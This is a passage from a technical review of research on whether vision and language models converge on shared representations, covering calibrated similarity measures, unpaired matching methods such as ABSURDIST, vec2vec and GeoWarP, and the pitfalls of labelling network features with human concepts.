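They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

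Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two spaces with identical distances also have identical neighbours.

### When calibration removes too much

The shuffled baseline can create or remove a trend. Shi and colleagues point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that CKA's chance level differs between layers, because it grows with the number of directions in which a layer varies substantially. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance score of 0.1, and another has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance score of 0.4. The observed maximum is 0.5, but the maximum after shuffling is about 0.4, so the calibrated score is 0.17. If researchers had chosen the first pair in advance and calibrated it alone, it would have scored 0.44.

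Shi and colleagues found the effect in some model families but not others. In LLaMA-1, the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In BLOOMZ it fell from 0.89 to −0.02, but in Pythia it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. For a version of CKA whose chance score is zero at every layer, calibration changed the correlation by 0.06 or less in every family. The trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction when the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network. They conclude that whether whole spaces converge remains an open question.

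Their explanation is incomplete. They had predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the trend reversed in that case too. The LLaMA-1 comparison also includes only three model sizes.

Clipping extreme activation values, a seemingly minor processing step, matters as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues clipped these values before comparing models. With clipping, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models agreed more with vision models, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours. Without clipping, larger models agreed less, and the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypotheses rely on trends of this kind, so such processing choices can affect the evidence for either.

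### Ten neighbours among 15 million

Even if neighbour agreement is real, it may not be very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent. A collection that small may contain few other vehicles to compare with a photograph of a particular car, so two models can agree on its neighbours because there are no closer matches.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA shared 13.5 per cent of their neighbours among 1,024 items and 0.8 per cent among 15 million. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 5.8 to 0.1 per cent. When k was always 1 per cent of the collection size (k = n/100), agreement stayed stable.

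An overlap of 0.8 per cent is still thousands of times chance, so it isn't noise. But the measure alone can't explain the fall, because pairs of models trained on the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections. The trend with language-model strength also disappeared at k = 10 among a million items, and returned at k = n/100. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. On this view, the local agreement that remained after calibration was coarse too, because Gröger and colleagues also used 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

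Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale, since with a fixed k, a larger collection tests smaller distances. Their own measurements on up to 16,384 images fit this explanation. Vision–language agreement fell steeply as the collection grew, agreement between vision models fell more slowly, and agreement between language models that differed only in their seeds hardly changed. The explanation is compatible with the conclusion that vision and language models agree less on fine distinctions, but it means that the two figures, 13.5 and 0.8 per cent, measure agreement at different scales, and neither is the true level.

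In a second set of experiments, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, whose class labels let them separate agreement between categories from agreement within them. They generated captions of up to 500 words for each photograph, so that low agreement would be harder to attribute to missing detail. Agreement increased with caption length up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. At that point, RSA between vision and language models was 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models. For CKA, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent.

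CKA looks better than RSA because a few directions dominate it. RSA was 0.75 on the three strongest components of each representation, which carried 80 per cent of the CKA weight, but 0.55 on all the components. Each model used the weaker components consistently, so they weren't noise, but the two models arranged inputs differently along them.

One result is some evidence against the idea that vision and language models share only coarse categories. When the researchers ranked distances separately within each class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for two vision models. The proportion was similar between classes, where vision and language models scored 0.79 and the least similar pair of vision models scored 0.94. With detailed captions, the models therefore partly agree on which pictures within a class are more alike, even though the very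 nearest neighbours in large collections rarely match.

### Poor captions can look like disagreement

Some of the gap may come from the captions used to measure it. Kutlu points out that different people describe the same scene differently, and that a language model's representation of a single caption includes whatever is peculiar to that caption. CKA then factors into

observed CKA = CKA* × Aₓ × Aᵧ,

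where CKA* is the alignment between the average representations of each scene, and the two A terms, each at most 1, measure how reliably a single image or caption reflects that average. Suppose a vision and a language model agree perfectly about scenes, but differences between captions contribute as much variance as differences between scenes, and in the same directions. A is then ½ for the text, so the observed CKA is 0.5. Averaging the representations of five captions would raise it to 0.83.

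The correction can change which models seem most aligned. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder agreed better with DINOv2 than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models. After correction, the encoder fell behind the Pythia family on one of the two datasets. To check the method, Kutlu used two captions per video clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with an average error of at most 0.004. The corrected score still measures agreement with a typical human description, so it leaves out anything people don't mention.

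Captions also affect whether better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the original trend levelled off for recent models when they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a newer vision model. On the Wikipedia captions, they found only a moderate correlation (0.46) between how good a language model was and how well it aligned with the vision model. On a dataset with careful human descriptions the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. How clean and informative the captions were probably mattered more than how long they were. Skill at school mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with alignment.

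In this study, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models shared over 30 per cent of their neighbours, more than the two halves of CLIP, which was trained to align images with text. Pairs from the same modality shared about 50 per cent. On the Wikipedia data, about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. Herbst and colleagues used 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so these results also concern coarse structure.

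### Shared links, different lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the Aristotelian account on other grounds. CKA covers the whole space and depends on distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which inputs are close. Because the measures differ in both scale and their use of distances, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

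Separating the two requires a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances. The study compared the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

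They then gave each shared link, and each shared neighbour, less weight if its length differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths after rescaling and τ here sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 1 per cent reduces the weight to 0.37. Local and global scores then fell almost equally, to 5.8 and 5.5 per cent of their original values. Some fall was inevitable with such a strict requirement. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the tolerance tightened, at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

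The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models, so the global score mostly repeats the local one. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, also agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models. It is not yet clear whether that agreement grows with model size.

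Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models put all distances in the same order and differ only in scale. They fitted a flexible increasing function from one model's squared distances to the other's, but it explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight line did. The models therefore differ in which inputs they place closer together, as well as by how much.

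### Broad categories and fine concepts

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper that Isola co-wrote, accepts much of this. It calls the extent of convergence unclear and describes the geometry that modalities share as mainly coarse, though still enough to roughly align image and text spaces without any paired examples. Alexei Efros co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave* and had advised three of the four researchers who proposed the original hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contained very similar information by design, unlike most data in the world.

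When a latent in a vision model and a latent in a language model both respond to a broad category such as cars, the inputs near those cars are likely to be similar in both models, which supports the match. A match between finer concepts has much less of this support, and the usual way of finding matches can hide the problem. A latent for cars seen from the side and a latent for sports cars could correlate well on 1,000 varied pictures with captions, because both are inactive on everything that isn't a car. To tell them apart, researchers would need many pictures of cars, including sports cars from other angles and ordinary cars from the side.

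Two models of the same modality have more in common. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models and found that they ordered the captions within each ImageNet class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so looking for fine-grained matches between them is more reasonable. Agreement between the spaces still doesn't identify the features, since rotated network C has the same distances as network A but no French neuron. Equal distances also don't guarantee that two systems represent the same things.

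## Matching from internal relations alone

The scores for whole spaces compare distances inside each network, but researchers can compute them only if they know which caption belongs to which picture. Sometimes nobody knows how the items pair up, as with a collection of images and an unrelated collection of texts, or the concepts of two people who share no language. Researchers then have to match items using only how the items within each system relate to one another.

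### Three concepts

Suppose one system has concepts a, b and c, and another has x, y and z, with these distances:

| First system | Second system | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | x to y | 1 |
| b to c | y to z | 2 |
| a to c | x to z | 3 |

Of the six one-to-one matches, only a–x, b–y, c–z preserves every distance. For example, b must match y because b's distances to the other two concepts are 1 and 2, and only y has the same distances.

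Now suppose the first system contains robin, sparrow and salmon. Robin and sparrow are 1 apart, and salmon is 2 from each. In the second system, x and y are 1 apart, and z is 2 from each. Salmon must be z, but robin could be either x or y. Both matches preserve every distance, so neither more precise measurements nor a better algorithm could choose between them using distances alone. A fourth concept that was closer to robin than to sparrow would settle the question, as would knowing the match for either robin or sparrow.

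Whole networks can have the same problem. Network B is network A with its two neurons swapped, where one neuron counts French words and the other counts digits. On paired inputs, a simple correlation reveals the swap. Without pairs, a researcher has only two clouds of points. If the two counts were independent and had the same distribution, A's cloud would look the same after the swap, and the researcher couldn't tell from the clouds which neuron counts French words. In real text the two counts have different distributions, which breaks the symmetry.

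### Letting matches support one another

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) introduced ABSURDIST, an algorithm for this problem, in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*. They were responding to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that if a concept's meaning depended on its relations to other concepts, two people with different beliefs could never share a concept. Goldstone and Rogosky replied that people need only corresponding concepts, not identical ones, and that internal relations can be enough to find which concepts correspond.

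ABSURDIST has a unit for every possible pair of concepts, one from each system. The unit's activation C(q, x) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the algorithm matches q with x. All units start near 0.5, with small random differences. In each round, a unit receives the input

N = αE + βR − χI.

E is any outside evidence that q and x correspond, such as a shared name. I is the average activation of the rival units, which match q or x with something else. R is the support from internal relations:

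R(q, x) = Σ exp(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) C(r, y) / (min(m, n) − 1),

where D is the distance within a system, m and n are the numbers of concepts, and the sum runs over every other pair r and y. A pair r–y supports q–x if r is about as far from q as y is from x, and its support counts for more if the algorithm already favours matching r with y. If N is positive, C rises by N(1 − C). If N is negative, C falls by |N|C.

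With distances of 1, 2 and 3, no outside evidence, and Goldstone and Rogosky's weights (β = 0.4, χ = 0.6), all nine units start at 0.5. The first round lowers the three correct units to between 0.46 and 0.49 and the six incorrect ones to 0.44. The gap then widens because the correct units support one another and the incorrect ones weaken. For robin and sparrow, the two possible matches get equal support, so the result depends on the random starting values.

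To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random in a plane, copied them, and moved each copy slightly, so they knew which points should match. When the typical displacement was 0.3 per cent of the width of the plane, ABSURDIST matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with 3 points, but in 74 per cent with 5 points and 92 per cent with 15. Larger systems have more possible incorrect matches, but each point also has more distances to identify it.

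Those distances can help indirectly. In one five-point system, two points had the same set of distances to the others (187, 278, 333 and 400), yet ABSURDIST always told them apart. It could do so because each had a different neighbour at distance 187, and those neighbours could themselves be told apart. Two concepts are interchangeable only if swapping them, perhaps along with others, leaves all the distances in the system unchanged.

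The algorithm tolerated very little noise. At a displacement of 0.6 per cent, it matched all 15 points correctly in only 17 per cent of trials. That is far above chance, but the distances in a vision model differ from those in a language model by much more than a displacement of this size would cause.

A little outside information greatly improved the matching. With 15 points and a displacement of 0.6 per cent, ABSURDIST found 31 per cent of the correct matches. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair a starting activation of 1. If this had fixed only that pair, accuracy would have risen to at most 35.6 per cent. The actual gain was much larger, because the known pair supported other correct pairs, which supported others in turn. In another test, which kept the total weight constant, the algorithm did best when it weighted internal relations and direct resemblance between the points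 equally.

### A harder assignment problem

The task can also be written as a search for the best permutation. Let X hold the distances within one system and Y those within the other. A permutation π sends item i to item π(i), and the best one minimises

Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))², summed over all i and j.

This is a quadratic assignment problem. In the linear version, which the Hungarian algorithm solves quickly, each possible pair has a fixed similarity. Here, how well a matches x depends on what b and c are matched with. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. Ten items have about 3.6 million permutations, which a computer can check one by one, but 40 items have about 10⁴⁸.

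The Gromov–Wasserstein relaxation replaces the permutation with a transport plan. It minimises

Σ (Xᵢₖ − Yⱼₗ)² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ, summed over i, j, k and l,

where Tᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from i to j. Ordinary optimal transport between latents needs a similarity for every pair across the two dictionaries, while this version needs only distances inside each system. It also allows the systems to have different numbers of items.

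An algorithm can still get stuck in a poor solution to the relaxed problem. If robin, sparrow and salmon each have a mass of one third, the objective is 0 for both perfect matches but 0.22 for the plan halfway between them, which splits robin and sparrow equally between x and y. An algorithm that improves its plan in small steps might therefore be unable to move from one region with a low objective to another, and in a larger problem most such regions contain wrong answers.

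### Matching images to words blind

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used quadratic assignment to match categories of images to their names. For each category, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of the images and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases containing the name. They then looked for the permutation that best preserved the distances between categories.

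Their solver adapts an older method by Hahn and Grant. It repeatedly solves linear assignment problems to raise a lower bound on the objective value of any match, and tests the assignments it finds. As with the Hungarian algorithm, an assignment that reaches the bound must be the best. The adapted version's memory use grows with the cube of the number of categories instead of the fourth power.

On the ten categories of CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 80 per cent, with DINOv2. On CINIC-10, which has the same categories but different pictures, it was 100 per cent. Random matching would get 10 per cent right.

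In one comparison on ten categories, finding the exact optimum gave the correct match every time, while two solvers that stopped at local optima averaged 34 and 38 per cent accuracy. But with another language model, the optimal match for DINOv2 on CIFAR-10 averaged only 69.5 per cent accuracy, and the result varied widely with the sample of images. These errors came from the distances themselves, because the solver had already found the match that preserved them best.

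Schnaus and colleagues also tried larger problems, with categories from CIFAR-100 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was high for some sets of fewer than 40 categories and fell as the sets grew. The solver could prove it had found the best match only up to 40 categories. At 100, a wide gap remained between the best match it found and the lower bound.

These larger tests weren't fully blind, because the researchers used the true correspondence to choose sets of categories whose distances agreed well between the two models. The results show that some sets can be matched without pairs, but not that someone without the answer key could find those sets. Averaging images by category also requires labels. When the researchers replaced the labelled categories in CIFAR-10 with clusters that an algorithm found in the images, DINOv2's accuracy was 51 per cent with one language model and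 37 per cent with another.

Schnaus and colleagues name symmetry as one reason arbitrary concepts may be impossible to match. Another is that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, barely appear in pictures.

### Translating embeddings with vec2vec

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present vec2vec, a method that learns to translate embeddings of whole texts from one model's space into another's. It trains on a million texts for each model, with no text in common, so it can't look for the same items in both sets.

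The translator is a neural network with adapters at each end. Input adapters A₁ and A₂ carry the two models' embeddings into a common space, a shared network T processes them there, and output adapters B₁ and B₂ carry them back out. The translations in the two directions are

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))) and F₂(v) = B₁(T(A₂(v))).

The training loss has four parts. The adversarial part trains additional networks, called discriminators, to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that they misclassify. Other discriminators do the same in the common space. This pushes the distributions of embeddings to match, but it doesn't ensure that each text's embedding is translated correctly. The reconstruction part penalizes changes to an embedding when it is mapped into the common space and back to its own. Cycle consistency does the same for translation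 into the other model's space and back, so that F₂(F₁(u)) is close to u. The last part keeps the dot products between translated embeddings consistent with those in the target space.

Together these conditions exclude many bad translations. For one pair of models, removing the cycle, dot-product or common-space adversarial condition reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero. But the conditions can't resolve a true symmetry. If robin and sparrow were equally common, a translation that swapped them could satisfy all four conditions perfectly.

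Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on five text-embedding models, which gives 20 directed pairs. For each translated embedding, they searched among 8,192 candidates for the nearest one in the target space and checked whether it came from the same text. On new texts from the training source, a set of questions and Wikipedia answers, this top-1 accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.00. Six of the pairs were easy because they involved only the three models built on BERT, whose embeddings were already compatible and scored at least 0.99 without translation. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated embeddings scored zero, so the accuracy came from vec2vec's translation.

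Performance was much less consistent on other kinds of text. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1.00 for two of the easy pairs down to 0.01 for translation in either direction between the models GTR and E5. The results from GTR to E5 also show how misleading an average similarity can be:

| Texts | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy | Mean cosine with the true embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
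| Tweets | 800 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

On the medical records, translated embeddings were about as close to their targets as before, but many other records were even closer. The correct record ranked about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for a random order. The translation therefore kept some information about the records, but not enough to identify them.

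Results for CLIP were also uneven. Translating text embeddings from CLIP to the Granite model had an accuracy of 0.72, but translation between CLIP and the GTE model failed almost completely in both directions.

### Choosing among runs without true pairs

Adversarial training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs with different random starting points. They did not state how they chose it. In a separate test, they did 15 runs each for a pair of related models and a pair of unrelated ones. Within a fixed amount of training, 14 runs for the related pair reached a top-1 accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with 3 for the unrelated pair.

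Calculating top-1 accuracy requires true pairs. If the researchers used it to pick the runs they reported, they relied on true pairs for selection, though not for training. Someone with only unpaired embeddings would have to pick runs using something like the training loss, and the paper doesn't test whether that would identify the good ones.

Schnaus and colleagues reran vec2vec in 2026 on the same kind of text and averaged over runs, because nobody can select the best run without supervision. They measured the fraction of candidates that ranked ahead of the correct one, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one. Vec2vec averaged 0.41, while two simpler methods scored 0.0003 or lower.

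One of these was *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), which assumes that a rotation is enough to connect the spaces. It first groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matches the cluster centres by quadratic assignment, using only the similarities between centres in the same space. It repeats this step 30 times because the clustering is noisy. The matched centres then serve as landmarks. Two embeddings from different models form a provisional pair if they have similar positions relative to the landmarks, and Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that best fits these pairs. The method applies the rotation, finds better pairs and repeats.

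This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec had taken one to seven days on a graphics processor. Top-1 accuracy was at least 0.96 for all 20 pairs, but runs on one pair of models often got stuck at a poorer solution until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. Even then, runs in one direction still failed occasionally. Dar described the failures using accuracy and rank, which again require true pairs. A user without true pairs would not know that a run had failed or that 30 clusters worked better than 20.

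Other geometric methods have done well within a single modality. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) report that their method, with little or no supervision, performed as well as supervised methods on tasks that included pairing words across languages.

### From text models to images

Vision and language models agree mostly on coarse structure, which makes them harder to match. GeoWarP, a 2026 method by Schnaus and colleagues, also begins with clusters but uses a stronger solver to match their centres. It then uses the current map and the Hungarian algorithm to match a batch of 10,000 images to 10,000 texts, updates the map from those matches with Procrustes analysis, and repeats.

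The researchers tested GeoWarP on 21 pairs of models with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and excluded the captions of the images used for fitting from the texts. On average, GeoWarP ranked 15.4 per cent of captions ahead of the correct one, or about 150 in a collection of 1,000. The average was 22.3 per cent for mini-vec2vec, and vec2vec was usually close to random. GeoWarP's ranking is accurate enough to find the kind of scene or object in a picture, but not its exact caption. Its average rose to 23.6 per cent when the images and texts came from different collections.

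A few known pairs helped GeoWarP considerably, as they did ABSURDIST. With 20 pairs, GeoWarP did at least as well as five of seven other methods did with 1,000.

GeoWarP's success also depended strongly on how similar the two spaces were. Across pairs of models from several sciences and from language, linear CKA explained 69 per cent of the variation in match quality. But computing CKA requires matched samples, so someone without them can't use it to predict how well matching will work. Schnaus and colleagues say there is currently no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match.

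Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that the quantity such methods maximise can be high even when the matches are wrong, so it can't be used to detect bad matches either. They fitted the same 21 pairs of vision and language models five times each, and counted a fit as a failure if more than 5 per cent of captions ranked ahead of the correct one. Of the 105 fits, 68 failed.

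Yin and colleagues reduced the problem by using several models at once. All the vision models can process the same images, and all the language models the same texts, so the correspondences within each modality are known even when those between modalities are not. They combined the vision models into one space and the language models into another, then searched for a single map between the two. None of the 105 fits failed, and the average error fell from 14.6 to 1.0 per cent. The combined spaces resembled each other more than any single vision model resembled a single language model, with a CKA of 0.73 against at most 0.68 for the single pairs.

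An error of 1 per cent is still large for fine distinctions, since among 40,000 captions about 400 would rank ahead of the correct one. When Yin and colleagues used the maps to classify images in ten other datasets, average accuracy was 19.6 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for separately fitted pairs. They also used paired images and captions to develop the method, but not to fit the maps.

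They check a map without using any true pairs of images and texts. To test the map between one vision model and one language model, they fit separate maps between other models, combine the resulting matches, and count how often the tested map produces the same ones. On COCO, low agreement identified failed maps. Maps that make unrelated mistakes are unlikely to agree on the same wrong caption. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If every vision model placed vans where every language model placed sports cars, all the maps could agree on the wrong match, and only outside information could correct it.

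## Matching network features to human concepts

Human labels are one source of outside information. If people could name what each latent represents in a vision model and a language model, they could match the two dictionaries by comparing the names. Some researchers start from examples of a concept and search the network for a neuron or direction that fits. Others start from a latent and write a description of it. A third group asks people and networks to make the same similarity judgments, then compares the dimensions behind their answers.

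### From labelled examples to a direction

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues developed for image classifiers, assigns concepts to single neurons. A segmentation program marks the parts of each picture that show objects such as airplanes and trees. The researchers compare these regions with the regions where each neuron is most active, and give the neuron the label that fits best. One network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars had neurons that matched "airplane", which was not one of the classes it had to predict.

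Kim and colleagues' (2018) concept activation vectors represent a concept as a direction in the activations of a whole layer. Researchers fit a linear probe that separates examples of the concept from random counterexamples, then take the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary. They can measure how well this direction aligns with the direction for a class, for instance to see whether stripes contribute to a "zebra" classification.

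That direction depends on the examples. In network A, for example, one neuron counts French words and the other counts digits. If the French examples have activations near (10, 0) and the counterexamples near (0, 5), the boundary with the widest margin is perpendicular to (10, −5), so the concept direction is about (0.89, −0.45). Digits then count as evidence against French, only because the French examples happened to contain fewer of them. Counterexamples without digits would have given the correct direction, (1, 0).

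*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes problems that better sampling can't fully solve. Network dissection can choose only among the concepts its segmentation program can label, so the best label may still be a poor one. The same region of a picture also fits several descriptions. Where people see a plane, a neuron may respond to any shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz treats this as a case of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Concept activation vectors let users choose any concept, but users must still define it with a limited set of examples, and the method finds only linear information.

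### From a latent to a description

An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes an explanation. A language model then receives the explanation without the activations and tries to predict where the latent is active.

In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model predicts the strength of each activation, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. Paulo and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests that need less compute. In detection, the model picks out the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers often summarise such tests with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive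 example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The AUROC barely penalises a label that is too broad. Suppose a latent is active only on pictures of dogs, and on all of them, and these make up 1 per cent of pictures. The label "pet" fits every dog picture and an equal number of other pictures. Half its predictions of activity are therefore false, but its AUROC is still 0.995 because it wrongly predicts activity on only 1 in 99 of the inactive pictures. Its F1 score is 0.67. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes sanity checks for this weakness. One check adds false positives to a correct concept and another removes true positives, and a sound score should fall in both cases.

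*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found labels of this kind in real dictionaries. The study compared 36 SAEs with 26 concepts, one for each letter of the alphabet. The chosen latent roughly matched the letter in only 5 per cent of the 936 combinations, and none matched exactly. More often, the latent covered almost all of the letter's tokens (a median of 97 per cent) but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as were in the concept. The extra tokens also had the letter near the start, so the SAE had learned a neighbouring concept. Scores on held-out data did not show this difference, and the study recommends scoring explanations on the whole vocabulary.

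### Three labels for the same pictures

A perfect score can also leave the label open. Suppose a latent is active on 50 photographs of dogs on leads in parks, and inactive on 50 photographs of kitchens, cars and offices. The labels "dog", "animal on a lead" and "fur near grass" all predict the 100 responses perfectly. A thousand more photographs of the same kinds wouldn't help. As with the latents for sports cars and for cars seen from the side, researchers need pictures on which the candidates disagree:

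| Further picture | "Dog" | "Animal on a lead" | "Fur near grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog without a lead on a sofa | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Goat on a lead in a paved yard | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Loose rabbit on a lawn | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If one of these labels is right, any two of the pictures are enough to identify it. The third helps detect cases where all the labels are wrong. A latent that is active on all three pictures may represent animals in general, while one that is active on none may activate only when a dog, a lead and grass appear together. Even a latent that is active only on the sofa picture could represent "dog or wolf", and testing that would require a picture of a wolf.

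Ordinary test sets contain few such pictures. Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs has 95 of dogs on leads in parks, 5 of dogs on sofas, and 900 with no animals. For a latent that represents dogs, the label "animal on a lead" would miss only the five sofa pictures and have an F1 of 0.97. If a language model writes its explanation from a handful of highly active examples, those examples might include none of the five.

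Räz suggests synthetic datasets in which researchers label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as the final classes. Räz also recommends combining methods that depend on different assumptions. A label is more credible when these methods agree, although they can all miss the same errors.

### Explanations of untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanation scores depend on a network having learned anything. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

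The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did worse in the smallest models. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Explanations of latents in random networks can be correct. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can find a latent that "the word river" correctly explains. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract, while latents in random networks kept responding to one or a few tokens. A high score is therefore evidence that an explanation predicts a latent's activity, but weak evidence that the network learned the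 concept in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, it found some that predicted the photographs' emotional content. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a randomly initialised BERT. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A probe also predicted this better than chance.

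Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a parameter that researchers estimate from data. The simplest test applies the same explanation method to many randomised copies of the network and checks whether the trained network scores higher than nearly all of them. For example, if 3 of 99 random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. For probes, they report that this kind of test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

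They call this a very low bar, and the example of the dog shows why. All three labels could easily do better on the trained network than on random ones. The more basic requirement is identifiability, which here means that different explanations must predict different data:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

The three labels predict the same data on photographs of parks, kitchens, cars and offices, so the requirement isn't met until the test includes the sofa and the lawn. Until then, an accurate report would list all three labels as possible.

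### Comparing dimensions behind similarity judgments

Researchers can also treat people as a second system and compare them with a network before naming anything. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), using an odd-one-out task in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. They used 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects and generated 20 million choices from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each set of three pictures, they measured the similarity of each pair by the dot product of the network's activations, then counted the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's choice.

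They then gave each picture a vector x and adjusted the vectors to predict the choices. In models of this kind, the probability that i and j form the most similar pair is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Rotating the vectors would not change these probabilities, so Mahner and colleagues required every entry to be zero or positive and favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, which rules out most rotations. They ran the procedure from 32 random starting points and kept the most reproducible result, which had 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

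Twelve people gave the network's dimensions labels such as "food-related" and "round", based on the pictures that scored high on each dimension. Three common methods supported the labels: highlighting the image regions that affected a dimension, generating pictures that maximised it, and altering the colour, shape or background of photographs.

The comparison with people was less favourable. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and the correlation declined steadily across the rest. In one well-matched pair, the top pictures for both dimensions showed animals, but some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. The training photographs may often have shown animals behind wire, much as the photographs in the earlier example showed dogs on grass. The label "animal" had seemed to fit both dimensions until the researchers looked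 for pictures that scored high on one and low on the other.

Overall, people relied mostly on what objects are, while the network relied more on how they look. The two often made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement on the task did not guarantee that their dimensions matched.

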